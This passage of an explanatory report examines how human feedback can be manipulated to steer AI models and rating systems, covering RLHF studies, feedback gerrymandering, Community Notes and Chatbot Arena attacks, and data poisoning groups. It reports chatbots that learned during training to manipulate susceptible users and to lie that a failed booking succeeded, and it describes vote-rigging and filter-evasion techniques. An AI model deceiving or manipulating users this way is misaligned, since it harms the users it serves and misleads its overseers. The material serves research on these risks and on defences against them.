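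Inferring a model's leanings from its annotators' backgrounds would therefore be risky. Balancing the groups may still help. Lerner and colleagues gave each group's model an equal vote and compared this ensemble with a single model trained on all the labels. For 9 of 24 combinations of gender, race, age and politics, the ensemble did significantly better, and it did significantly worse for none.

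### When a model can tell its raters apart

A small group can have a large effect if the model learns to recognize its members. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct through repeated rounds of KTO, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about harmful urges, such as taking drugs. Susceptible users approved of answers that encouraged the urge, and the rest preferred sound advice.

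Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could recognize them from background details in the prompt that suggested they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues report that the targeting also appeared when the prompts didn't describe the susceptible users as gullible.

The other 98% couldn't outvote this small group because they rated responses to prompts that lacked those details. The result works like a backdoor, except that the trigger is a description of a person and arose from ordinary training without an attacker.

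Some sincere ratings mislead because the rater can't see what happened. In one setting, a chatbot tried to book a ticket with a tool that always failed, and the user saw only the chatbot's messages. Users tended to give bad ratings when it admitted the error. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through, and users rated it favourably because they believed it.

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent these behaviours by mixing standard safety examples into the training data, but this had little effect even when the examples made up as much as 75% of it. They also had GPT-4o-mini screen out harmful conversations before training, which often helped. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot trained on the screened conversations stopped lying about the booking and began talking users out of making one. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity missed much of the harm. When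 2% of users were susceptible, the therapy chatbot scored the same as the original model on these tests.

Harmful behaviour also increased in three Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. But Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, which they designed to reward bad answers. The experiments show what training can do if such people exist, but they do not measure how common such people are.

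Some evidence about real people has appeared since. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, make moral judgments for them or take over personal decisions. Even the most common severe kind, in which a user could come to hold false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe signs of these problems had an above-average rate of thumbs-up.

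Those ratings may well have been sincere at the time. In some conversations, users sent personal messages that Claude had written and later said they regretted it. A rating given before the regret would record only the earlier opinion. Sharma and colleagues also found that a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred the answer more likely to cause these problems.

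The study doesn't show that training on these ratings changed Claude's behaviour. Conversations with such signs became more common in the rated data between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues couldn't determine why. They note that the kind of people leaving ratings may have changed, which would produce a trend even if the model had stayed the same.

### Who judges what

Even if a company chooses its raters instead of relying on volunteers and gives each the same amount of work, somebody has to decide who judges which answer. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026), in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, show that this decision can steer a model even if every judgment is truthful and the training method stays fixed. The name comes from electoral gerrymandering, where officials redraw district boundaries to change who wins.

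Their example has two raters, Alice and Bob, who each have time to judge one chatbot answer. Alice is more likely than Bob to call health answers unsafe, and Bob is more likely than Alice to call political answers unsafe. Alice is initially assigned the political answer and Bob the health answer. If the person in charge swaps the assignments, each rater still judges one answer and each answer still gets one judgment, but both answers become more likely to be called unsafe. If, for illustration, each rater calls 80% of answers unsafe on their stricter topic and 20% on the other, the swap raises the expected number of unsafe verdicts from 0.4 to 1.6 out of two.

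Liu and colleagues tested this on a larger scale with datasets in which many people had already judged the same items. They simulated a collector, who hands out the tasks, by revealing only some of the judgments. The collector had to keep each person's workload and the number of judgments per item fixed. In the tests on chatbot answers, each item also needed a set number of judgments from each demographic group.

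The collector could see people's past judgments and the text of the new items, but not how anyone would judge those items. A prediction method estimated how likely each person was to call each new item unsafe. It started from everyone's pooled judgments and adjusted for how that person had differed from the pool on similar items. The collector then chose the permitted assignment of people to items with the highest predicted total of "unsafe" judgments.

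The collector can't change the total by reassigning a rater who is equally strict about every topic. Each rater completes the same number of tasks under every assignment, so this rater's strictness adds the same amount whichever topics they rate. The collector can only exploit raters who are stricter about some topics than others. Fixing everyone's workload stops the collector from giving strict raters more work, but not from choosing which topics each person rates.

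In the chatbot safety tests, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small language model, on the selected judgments and counted how many new answers it flagged as unsafe. They compared that count with the average for six assignments made without looking at anyone's judgments.

| Test on chatbot safety | Raters | Judgments per rater | Change in answers flagged unsafe (percentage points) | 95% interval |
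|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350-item dataset, first split | 104 | 3 | +63 | 48 to 77 |
| 350-item dataset, second split | 104 | 3 | +5 | 0.05 to 13 |
| 990-item dataset, smaller design | 144 | 3 | +9 | 5 to 13 |
| 990-item dataset, larger design | 144 | 9 | +6 | −3 to 14 |

The 63-point result shows that the effect can be very large, but it isn't typical. In the second test, which divided the same dataset's items differently, the change was only 5 points. With a different language model, Mistral-7B, the increases in the two tests were 37 and 2 points. The size of the effect a collector can produce evidently depends on the items as well as the raters.

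The last result in the table is too uncertain to count as evidence of steering. Its interval includes zero. When Liu and colleagues used two other judgment-blind assignments for comparison, the estimate was a fall of about 6 points, and that interval also included zero. In the same design, models trained on the six judgment-blind assignments disagreed with one another on an average of 13% of decisions. Who judges what can therefore affect a model considerably, even if nobody is trying to steer it.

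Steering worked in both directions on a dataset in which 48 people had rated how hazardous the scenes in short videos looked. Each person rated 18 of 288 training videos, and each video got three ratings. A collector trying to raise the trained model's scores raised them by 3.6 points on a 100-point scale, and one trying to lower them lowered them by 3.5. Many scores were close to the cut-off for calling a video highly hazardous, so even shifts of this size raised the share of videos above it by 12 percentage points in the first case and lowered it by 9 in the second.

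### What the collector needs to know

To find out which information mattered, Liu and colleagues altered the histories that the collector used. With accurate histories, the models steered upward and downward were 7.0 points apart on the video test. The gap disappeared when the researchers shuffled which past videos each person's unusual ratings belonged to, so the collector was exploiting the link between people and topics.

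Longer histories also made the collector more effective. The gap was 2.3 points when the collector could link 16 past ratings to each person, 4.9 with 64, and 7.0 with all 288. With 16, the results weren't clearly different from those with the wrong people's histories. If a company keeps rater identifiers to spot accounts that always vote together, the same records could help a collector steer the model.

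### Limiting the collector's choices

In the most successful remedy, Liu and colleagues set half the assignments by a rule that ignored everyone's judgments and let the collector choose the rest. The gap between the upward and downward models fell from 7.0 points to 2.8, and with a second image model it fell from 9.0 to 3.5. Both are reductions of about 60%, and the company would still collect all 864 ratings. However, whoever schedules the work would have less freedom to consider availability or expertise. Liu and colleagues report this result only for the video ratings, so it may not carry over to chatbot answers.

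They also tried setting quotas by topic, requiring each person to judge a fixed number of items from each group of similar ones. On the videos, this left a gap of 5.0 points, compared with 6.5 when the groups were arbitrary. Topic quotas didn't reliably help with chatbot answers. In one test, the gap in unsafe flags was 24 percentage points larger with them than with arbitrary quotas. Quotas probably work only if the groups match the subjects that people disagree about.

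A company can also correct the trained model's scores using a separate set of ratings that the collector didn't control. On the video test, shifting all the scores by a constant left some of the steering in place. Rescaling them as well brought the remaining changes in high-hazard flags close to zero, at −1 and −2 percentage points, though the intervals were wide. The extra ratings must come from a fair assignment.

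None of these experiments involved a real collector with a motive to cheat, and nobody has shown that a company has steered a model this way. Rules that remove the incentive to misreport would not prevent such steering, because the raters have no such incentive, and a filter for suspicious ratings could remove only sincere ones.

### Why participation counts aren't enough

A company might try to show that its feedback was representative by publishing how many people took part, which groups they belonged to and how much work each did. A theorem by Liu and colleagues implies that those figures can be identical for datasets with opposite majorities. In its smallest case, 27 people each rank three answers. For each of the three pairs, 15 people prefer one answer and 12 the other. Each person judges only one pair, and each pair gets nine votes.

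All 27 people vote honestly and only once, but a collector who knows everyone's rankings can choose which nine vote on a pair so that the less popular answer wins six to three. The collector can do this for one, two, or all three pairs at once, and can give the more popular answer a seven-to-two majority in any remaining pair.

Liu and colleagues constructed these rankings so that every outcome was possible, which is not always true of real data. Using the chatbot safety data, they set 120 problems to test whether a collector who knew every judgment could produce a chosen pattern of results within the quotas. In 29 cases, the collector could not. In the 87 solvable cases that required any change, the number of new assignments needed was between one and two times the number of labels a forger would have had to flip. Reassigning honest raters can therefore take nearly as few changes as falsifying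 their votes, and it leaves no false votes for an auditor to find.

An auditor would need to know which raters judged which items, how the company assigned them, and what the people making the assignments knew about the raters. Liu and colleagues recommend that audits record the assignment rules and access to information alongside the counts. The auditor could then compare the actual judgments with judgments from assignments made without looking at any rater's history.

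Companies need to keep different records for chatbot ratings because users choose their own questions and decide whether to rate the answers. The number of people who left a rating is hard to interpret unless the company also reports how many saw similar answers without rating them, broken down by topic and type of user. Even a complete count of GPT-4o's thumbs-up ratings would have left out everyone who disliked the flattery and closed the window without clicking.

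## Has coordinated rating been seen in systems people use?

Organised groups have tried to influence public ratings, but the best-documented examples come from systems that publish or rank content, not from chatbots that learn from feedback. None of the campaigns or tests on Community Notes, Chatbot Arena and similar systems is a confirmed case of raters changing a deployed chatbot. Ratings may have contributed to GPT-4o's flattery, but OpenAI reported no coordination.

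The evidence also varies in strength. Observers have watched a few campaigns happen, but most of the numbers come from simulations that apply a real system's rules to invented ratings or past votes.

### How Community Notes weighs ratings

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, lets users write notes that correct misleading posts or add context to them. Other users rate the notes, and X shows a note publicly if enough contributors from different points of view rate it as helpful. X publishes both the algorithm and the ratings, so outsiders can study the system far more closely than they can study any chatbot's training.

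A rater can call a note helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The algorithm models each rating as

rating = μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note)

Here μ is raters' overall tendency to call notes helpful, i(rater) is how lenient this rater is, and i(note) is how helpful the note is. The two f terms represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when the two lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. The algorithm estimates all these numbers from the ratings, without being told anyone's politics. It does this through matrix factorization, a technique that recommender systems also use to predict what a person will like.

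*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic rule for publishing a note. The note's helpfulness score must be at least 0.4, and its viewpoint score must be between −0.5 and 0.5. The note must also pass some further checks.

Agreement across viewpoints counts for more than raw votes. Suppose that 100 people of average leniency, each with a viewpoint of +1 or −1, rate each of two notes. All 80 raters on one side rate the first note "helpful", and all 20 on the other rate it "not helpful". The second note is rated "helpful" by 70% of the raters on each side. With μ at 0.17, the value the algorithm produced from X's full data, the first note has a helpfulness of 0.33 and a viewpoint of 0.5, so it fails both tests. The second has a helpfulness of 0.53 and a viewpoint of zero, so it passes, with 70 favourable votes to the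 first note's 80.

This leaves out a penalty on large values, which is five times as strong for helpfulness and leniency as for viewpoint. When a shared viewpoint could explain a run of good ratings, the algorithm therefore tends to attribute them to the viewpoint instead of the note's helpfulness. In *Needs More Ratings*, Laprevotte (2026) calculates that the penalty has the same effect as starting every note with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. The second note in the example would need about 28 ratings, at the same 70%, to reach a score of 0.4. An extra "helpful" rating from someone who shares a note's viewpoint can even lower its score.

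All this makes it hard for one political side to publish a note by numbers alone. Blocking a note is easier, because attackers only have to keep its score below 0.4. After the penalty, the second note scores about 0.49 with 100 ratings. If 17 more accounts, spread evenly across both viewpoints, rated it unhelpful, its score would fall just below 0.4, though those accounts would supply less than 15% of the ratings. They would also need a record of ordinary ratings on other notes, because the algorithm discounts harsh ratings from people who rate everything harshly.

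### Simulated attacks on Community Notes

Nobody knows which notes in real data deserve publication or which raters are lying, so Truong and colleagues simulated notes and raters with known qualities, generated ratings from them, and ran X's open-source algorithm on those ratings. Each main dataset had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings, distributed among notes and raters much as they are on X.

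Even with honest raters, the algorithm left more than 40% of helpful notes unpublished in the main tests, although Truong and colleagues elsewhere give 30–40% for their baseline, which had no political polarization. The unpublished share rose above 80% when raters varied greatly in leniency. In a separate test where 2,000 raters each judged all 2,000 notes, the algorithm missed only 1.3% of helpful notes. It can evidently work well with plenty of data, but most notes on X get ratings from only a tiny fraction of raters.

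The researchers then added dishonest raters, who rated unhelpful notes normally but reversed their judgment on any note helpful enough to publish. These raters didn't coordinate. When they made up about 12% of all raters and always behaved this way, the algorithm published only unhelpful notes.

A second group attacked only helpful notes with one political leaning. The effect became visible when the group reached about 5% of raters, and at about 20% the group blocked all of the targeted notes. The share of targeted notes that the algorithm published fell from around 20% to 1%, while notes with the opposite leaning were almost unaffected. To block 90% of the targeted notes, the group had to make up between 5% and 19% of raters, depending on how the honest raters behaved. It needed fewer members when the honest raters were polarized or mostly rated notes from one side.

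### Why the filter for unreliable raters fails

Community Notes has a filter meant to catch dishonest raters. It compares each person's ratings with the status the algorithm gives the notes, and discards that person's ratings if fewer than two thirds match. In the simulations, this worked when there were few dishonest raters, because helpful notes still earned "helpful" status and the people who had marked them down stood out.

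The filter is vulnerable because it has no independent measure of which notes are helpful and relies on a consensus that the dishonest raters help to form. Once there are enough of them, helpful notes start to lose their status. A false "not helpful" rating then no longer conflicts with the result, so the filter keeps the raters who gave it. Honest raters who called the note helpful may now disagree with the consensus. In the test with uncoordinated attackers, this happened at about 12%, the same point at which the error rates reached 100%.

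A careful coalition might not need to move the consensus. Under the two-thirds rule, a member could lie in up to a third of their ratings and still pass, provided the rest matched the published results. Someone who cares about only one politician or one company could easily stay within that limit.

### How far the simulations apply to X

The simulated attackers knew which notes were truly helpful, a large advantage over a real group, which would have to guess and would sometimes disagree. The simulation also placed every rater and note at one point on a single scale of viewpoints, as the algorithm does. Truong and colleagues consider this the easiest test for the algorithm, since real people can disagree in several ways at once. They used the code that X published in June 2025. According to Laprevotte, X has since added a second model that can publish notes with fewer ratings, so the exact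 thresholds may no longer hold.

X's data from June 2025 contained about 1.15 million raters, so 12% would be nearly 140,000 people. Few groups could organize that many accounts. But an attack on a single note only has to outweigh the people who rate that note. Notes averaged about 71 ratings each, so 18 more would make up a fifth of the new total.

Evidence from real ratings supports part of this account. Truong and colleagues cite a study in which 74% of misleading posts on X that had accurate notes never displayed them. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 notes that had passed all the main tests except the one for helpfulness. A third had ratings that were good enough to pass, but too few ratings. Among these notes, 44% of those at least 180 days old got no further ratings after the first day from anyone whose ratings counted.

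These figures describe ordinary shortages of ratings and don't show that anyone was attacking the system, but they do suggest an opportunity for a group that arrives late, when few honest raters are still voting. Such a group might also try to get a note published, though this should be difficult because a note needs agreement across viewpoints. But the algorithm can only use the viewpoints it has inferred, and Laprevotte cites earlier work showing that well-placed accounts can fake agreement between opposing sides. Some members of a coalition could rate like the left for a while and others like the right, then all support the same note.

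### A campaign on Telegram

The Columbia Journalism Review describes what appears to be a real attempt to remove a note. An account called Shadow of Ezra had claimed, without credible evidence, that Jacqueline Kennedy sought methamphetamine under the guise of vitamin B shots. A note refuting the claim earned "helpful" status about three hours after being proposed. Shadow of Ezra then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as unhelpful. About a day later, the note's status went back to "needs more ratings".

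Columbia University's Tow Center found at least twenty other cases in which this channel or another, called The General, asked subscribers to rate notes. The coordination is well documented because the organizers posted their instructions publicly. Its effect is less certain. X recalculates its scores every hour, and a note's status can change for up to two weeks as ordinary ratings come in, so this note might have lost its status anyway. Because X publishes its ratings, a researcher could check whether a burst of negative ones followed the Telegram message and whether the note would have kept its status without them.

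Even if the note later recovers, a group that removes it for a single day may get most of what it wants, because most of a post's readers see it early. A chatbot company that trains on ratings every few weeks would have much longer to notice a burst like this than one that updates its model every few hours, as Cursor does.

### Rigging votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks AI models by public vote. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and picks the better one. The site then reveals the models' names and counts the vote. It turns the votes into scores using the Bradley-Terry formula, as a reward model does, but it scores whole models instead of single answers. A false vote changes only the ranking, not the models, but a high rank is valuable publicity.

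Hiding models' names is supposed to stop people voting for a favourite. Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*. The simplest method, asking "Who are you?", identified the model's family or maker more than 90% of the time for each of the seven models they list. But Chatbot Arena discards votes when an answer gives away the model's name.

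Their second method identifies the target model by the words it uses rather than by its name. The attacker chooses a prompt in advance, collects 50 answers to it from the target and 50 from a mixture of other models, and trains a simple program to tell them apart. The attacker then enters the same prompt on the site and votes only if the program identifies an answer as the target's. With the best kinds of prompts, such as math problems or questions in languages other than English, the program was more than 95% accurate for most of the 22 models tested. The researchers estimated that building the program cost about $440.

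To estimate how many votes an attacker would need, researchers added false votes to a copy of the site's records of about 1.7 million real votes. An attacker has to enter many prompts for each vote they cast, because the target model appears in only a small share of the pairs.

| Change in rank | False votes needed | Prompts the attacker must enter | False votes as a share of the model's existing votes |
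|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 | 3.5% |
| 3rd to 2nd | 903 | 60,000 | 1.2% |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 | 0.7% |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 | 6.6% |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 | 16% |

The 696 votes that lift a model from second place to first are 0.04% of all the votes on the site but 3.5% of the votes involving that model, which is another example of the concentration effect. The last row shows that a model with few votes can climb several places with a small number of false votes, though these make up a much larger share of its total. Submitting the prompts takes the most effort. At one a minute, 45,000 prompts would take one person 750 hours, so an attacker would almost certainly automate the work.

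### Votes that don't involve the target

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to waste fewer prompts. Chatbot Arena fits all the scores together, so a vote between any two models can affect a third. Suppose model B ranks just above model A. A false vote for model C over B lowers B's score and helps A overtake it. Preference data has the same weakness, as the Borda count example showed.

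An attacker who uses this method needs to recognize every model, and then votes in whichever way helps the target most. In a simulation where the attacker always knew the models' names, 20,000 votes raised the target by about ten places on average. Voting only when the target appeared raised it by about four. The first method still raised the target by five or six places when the target never appeared in the attacker's comparisons.

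The two studies count votes differently, which can make their results look contradictory. Min and colleagues count every comparison the attacker takes part in, while Huang and colleagues count only those in which the attacker recognizes the target, so the 20,000 votes are comparable to the prompts in the table. Min and colleagues write in their abstract that hundreds of votes can improve a ranking, but their main results rely on 20,000 or more. Their targets started well down the leaderboard on average, so a gain of ten places doesn't mean the same effort would put a model in first place.

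In a more realistic simulation with 25 models, the attacker had to identify the models with a trained classifier while other people were also voting. The target model rose about five places when the attacker had the full voting records and about three when the attacker had only the public scores.

### What researchers tried on the live site

Neither team cast false votes on the real leaderboard, but Min and colleagues tested whether their classifier could recognize answers from the live site. It identified 328 of 360 answers (91%) from three models. The test was narrow, since the site hosted more than 190 models at the time, but it shows that the method can work on answers generated outside a laboratory.

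*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports another live test. The researchers asked anonymous models on the site to identify themselves, partly because they knew the site would discard the resulting votes, leaving the rankings unaffected. They identified 64 unreleased models from 10 companies and failed to identify 14 others. *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards* (2026) describes how an attacker could also recognize image generators on similar voting sites, because each generator's pictures tend to cluster together when a program compares them.

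Chatbot Arena already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote, and checks for suspicious users when Huang and colleagues told its operators about the attack in August 2024. The two groups then worked together on further defences, and the site began adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated visitors. These measures make it harder to create accounts and cast votes, but they don't make an attack impossible. In a note in the same paper, the operators write that they don't know of any attempt to manipulate the leaderboard. This doesn't show that nobody tried, because Huang and colleagues also found that attackers can easily evade checks for unusual voting patterns if they vote in line with the public ranking whenever the target model isn't in the comparison.

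Min and colleagues got a similar result with a filter that discards surprising votes. Its strictest version removed any vote for a model whose chance of winning, estimated from past votes, was below 30%. The target still gained six or seven places. A filter like this would also discard honest votes for a weak model that happened to give the better answer.

A company that trains on its own users' ratings can resist coordinated rating somewhat better than the Arena can. It can require accounts and link ratings to a long history of use, and it doesn't have to publish a leaderboard that shows attackers whether they are succeeding. But people rating its chatbot don't need to work out which model wrote the answer, as attackers would in the Arena.

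### What happened to Tay

People often cite Tay as the first case of users corrupting a chatbot. Microsoft released it on Twitter in 2016, and it soon began posting racist and otherwise offensive messages. The company suspended it within 16 hours, after it had sent more than 96,000 tweets, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" and accepted responsibility for not foreseeing it.

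Coordinated users clearly changed what Tay posted, but ratings don't seem to have played a part. PCWorld reported that Microsoft didn't explain exactly how the attack worked, and that many people believed users told the bot to "repeat after me" and it both repeated and learned the phrase. If so, the attackers supplied the text themselves. Some of the worst tweets may not have involved any learning, because a bot that repeats whatever users tell it can be offensive without changing. Tay is good evidence that people will organize to spoil a public chatbot for fun, but we can learn little from it about how many false ratings a modern chatbot could withstand.

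### The groups that poison web text

The organized groups that attracted attention in 2026 have also worked with text. *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a project that asks website owners to hide links to corrupted data in their pages. The data includes code with deliberate errors, and the organizers hope AI companies' crawlers will collect it for training. They say they want to damage AI systems in general, which they regard as a threat to humanity.

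A Reddit group that started in January 2026 had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Its members post absurd falsehoods in the style of ordinary news or conversation. After a coordinated round of posts, the search engine DuckDuckGo for a time showed users an AI summary containing the claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies on June 7, 2026. The search engine may have read the posts while answering, in which case no model's weights changed. Reddit took no action against the group because it considers the group satire.

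Planting text is more practical than submitting false ratings for a loose group of volunteers. One post can reach several companies' systems, and anyone can check whether it worked by asking those systems a question. A false rating goes to a single company, which may never train on it, and the rater can't tell what effect it had. Ratings are therefore less attractive to people who want quick, visible results, though not necessarily to a more patient business or government.

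The Reddit campaign left public posts and a public mistake, and the Telegram campaign left public instructions. A group that organized in private to rate a chatbot's answers would leave most of its traces in the company's own records, where outsiders would find them harder to discover. The shortage of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that such campaigns are rare.

### A public consultation with 90,000 suspected bots

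Bots can now overwhelm even official consultations. In October 2023, the UK government asked the public about its plans to reduce smoking and youth vaping, and received 118,756 responses. The health department classified 90,835 of them, or 76%, as the work of bots, according to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026). Almost all of these opposed restrictions on disposable vapes, while four out of five of the remaining responses supported them. If everyone had answered that question, counting the bots would have cut the apparent support from 80% to about 19%.

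The attempt failed. The department left the suspected bots out of its analysis, as Bowthorpe (2026) reports in *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’*, and the ban on disposable vapes went ahead. The unidentified attackers made detection easy. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports that none of the flagged responses contained written text, and that all but two answered just three questions.

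The researchers who studied the case couldn't check the department's classification, so some real people may be among the 90,835, and they couldn't identify the senders. A simple script can fill in multiple-choice boxes, so the culprits weren't necessarily AI bots, as some reports describe them. The University of Bath calls the study the first documented evidence of such interference in a public health consultation, but a US case from 2018 looks very similar. A single bot submitted at least 255,000 anti-vaping comments to the Food and Drug Administration about flavoured vaping products in four days, according to a watchdog group cited in the Washington Examiner's *FDA hit with bot-generated wave of fake comments on flavored vapor products*.

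The bots in the British case were detected because they were so numerous and uniform, and a company that collects chatbot ratings would probably also notice a crude flood of thumbs-up ratings on one topic. But a rating, often just one click, contains even less information than a consultation response. Someone who spread the same clicks over many accounts and several months, and rated plenty of other answers honestly, would be much harder to detect.

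## Can a training method remove the incentive to misreport?

Suppose five raters each report how many paragraphs a chatbot's answers should have, and their ideal values are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. If the developer uses the mean and everyone reports honestly, answers will have 4 paragraphs. The rater who wants 10 can report 30 instead, which raises the mean to 8, much closer to their ideal. If the developer uses the median, or middle value, answers will have 3 paragraphs whether that rater reports 10 or 30.

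A rater whose ideal is above the median can change the median only by reporting a number below it, which moves the result further from their ideal. Likewise, a rater below the median can only push it up. The median is therefore strategyproof, meaning that no rater can gain by misreporting a preference, as long as each rater has one ideal value and likes results less the further they are from it. A 1980 result by the economist Hervé Moulin also shows that, under the median, no group can misreport in a way that makes all its members better off.

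### What a coalition can do to a median

A strategyproof rule removes a reason to lie, but coalition members who really want an extreme result can still influence the outcome by reporting their preferences honestly.

Suppose 20 of 100 raters report an extremely high value. The median then has 50 of the 80 honest reports below it and 30 above, which puts it at the honest raters' 62.5th percentile. More generally, if a coalition making up a share c of raters does this, the median falls at the 1/(2(1 − c)) quantile of the honest reports. Once the coalition reaches half of the raters, it can set the median to any value it likes.

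| Coalition's share of raters | Honest percentile that becomes the median | Shift in the median | Shift in the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55.6th | 0.14 | 1 |
| 20% | 62.5th | 0.32 | 2 |
| 30% | 71.4th | 0.57 | 3 |
| 40% | 83.3rd | 0.97 | 4 |

(Shifts are in standard deviations of the honest values, which follow a bell curve. The coalition reports a value ten standard deviations above the honest average.)

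The median does much better than the mean here, but only because most honest raters are close to the middle. If 55% of honest raters want two paragraphs and 45% want ten, a coalition with just over 9% of all reports can move the median from two to ten. The threshold matches the earlier voting calculation because, when reports take only two values, the median is the majority choice.

### How one rater can mislead a training method

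Language models have many features to adjust, and raters usually compare answers instead of reporting numbers. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues studied this harder case in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). They assume that a rater's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's features, such as length or warmth. An honest rater compares answers using their true weights, with some random error, while a dishonest rater chooses false weights and answers every comparison as if those were the true ones.

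A training method is strategyproof if a rater can't get a higher expected reward from the final policy by answering according to false weights instead of honestly, whatever data the other raters submit. It is ε-strategyproof if lying can raise a rater's expected reward by at most ε.

They found that two existing methods for raters who disagree fail this test. One of them estimates each rater's weights and chooses the policy with the highest total reward. Suppose one rater cares only about helpfulness and another only about warmth, each with a weight of 1. Answer A scores 0.5 on both features, while answer B scores 0.75 on helpfulness and 0 on warmth. A's total reward is 1 and B's is 0.75, so the method chooses A. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth, with a weight of −1, A's apparent total falls to 0.5 and the method chooses B. The first rater's actual reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75,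 and the other rater's falls from 0.5 to 0.

A rater can do more damage with a feature that nobody cares about, such as the number of semicolons. In a version of Kleine Buening and colleagues' example with ten raters, nine each give helpfulness a weight of 1/9. Answer A scores almost 1 on helpfulness, so its total reward is almost 1. Answer B is unhelpful, but it scores 0.01 on a feature that the tenth rater values, and it scores slightly higher on semicolons than A does on helpfulness. The tenth rater falsely reports a weight of 1 on semicolons, which makes B appear marginally better, so the method chooses it. The tenth rater gains 0.01, while the total reward falls from almost 1 to 0.01.

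This works because the method lets one rater claim a preference as strong as those of the other nine combined. The rater can do this using only comparisons, by always choosing the answer with more semicolons, because the Bradley-Terry formula treats consistent choices as a sign of strong preference. Methods that pool everyone's labels have a similar weakness, because they are linked to the Borda count, a voting rule that lets raters gain by misranking other answers.

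### Why a strategyproof method can perform badly

Kleine Buening and colleagues also proved that any strategyproof method, meaning one that gives raters no incentive to lie, will in some cases achieve no more than 1/k of the best possible total reward, where k is the number of raters. With ten raters, that limit is 10%, even with unlimited data.

The proof relies on the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite published separately in the 1970s. The theorem covers voting rules that choose one winner from voters' rankings without using chance. If voters may submit any ranking and at least three options can win, any strategyproof rule must be a dictatorship, in which one particular voter always gets their favourite among the options that can win. Under any other such rule, somebody can gain by lying for at least one set of voters' preferences, though not necessarily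 in every election.

To apply this to training, Kleine Buening and colleagues turn an election into a training problem with a single prompt. Each candidate becomes a possible answer with its own feature, and each voter becomes a rater. A rater gets a reward of 1 from their favourite answer, very slightly less from their second choice, and almost nothing from the rest. A strategyproof training method would then also give a strategyproof voting rule, so it must either always follow one rater's preferences or limit its choice to at most two of the answers, whatever the raters report.

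Both possibilities can lead to a much lower total reward than necessary. Suppose there are k raters and the method always follows one of them, the dictator. Everyone else ranks the dictator's favourite answer last, and their own favourite is the dictator's second choice. The method picks the dictator's favourite, which gives a total reward of about 1, when the other answer would have given about k. If the method can instead choose only two answers, the raters might all agree that two other answers are the best, and the total reward would be close to zero.

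Choosing at random can remove the incentive to misreport, but it can also produce answers that serve the raters poorly as a group. A random dictatorship draws one rater by lot and picks that rater's favourite answer, so nobody has a reason to lie. Suppose each of k raters has a different favourite, worth 1 to them and about 0 to everyone else, and they all share a second choice worth nearly 1 to each of them. The draw always produces an answer with a total value of about 1, while the shared second choice would have given about k.

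These are worst cases, and they assume that raters could rank the options in any order. The theorem doesn't apply to the paragraph example because a rater whose ideal is 10 can't prefer 1 to 4. To find a strategyproof method that performs well, researchers must therefore assume something about what raters want or what the model can do.

### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that takes a median for each feature separately:

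1. Fit a separate set of feature weights to each rater's comparisons.
2. Draw a confidence set around each estimate, containing all the weights that the rater might plausibly have. More comparisons make it smaller.
3. Pick one set of weights from each rater's confidence set and take the median for each feature. Doing this for every possible combination gives a set of plausible medians.
4. Score each policy by its lowest reward under any of those medians, and choose the policy with the highest score.

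The last step makes the method pessimistic, because it selects a policy that does reasonably well under all the plausible medians over one that does very well under some and badly under others.

The method also assumes that the model's achievable feature averages form a box, so the developer can set each feature anywhere in its range without affecting the others. The best policy then sets a feature to the top of its range if its median weight is positive and to the bottom if it is negative. If the developer knew everyone's reported weights exactly, this would amount to a majority vote on each feature. Exaggerating a weight would change nothing, and reversing its sign could only hurt the rater who did it.

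In practice, features often can't be set independently. For example, adding detail to an answer usually makes it longer, so a developer can't maximize detail and minimize length at the same time.

Because the developer has to estimate the weights, the method is only approximately strategyproof. With high probability, a rater can gain at most

constant × κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

by lying. Here d is the number of features, k the number of raters, n the number of comparisons each rater makes, and δ the chance that the bound fails. The coverage term κ is large when a rater's comparisons give little information about some policy that training might choose. Halving the bound takes about four times as many comparisons per rater.

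A second bound limits how far the policy's average reward can fall below the best possible. One part of the bound shrinks as the number of raters, k, grows. The other part comes from errors in the estimated weights and is proportional to k/√n, where n is the number of comparisons each rater makes. If a company doubles the number of raters, each must therefore make about four times as many comparisons to keep the second part from growing.

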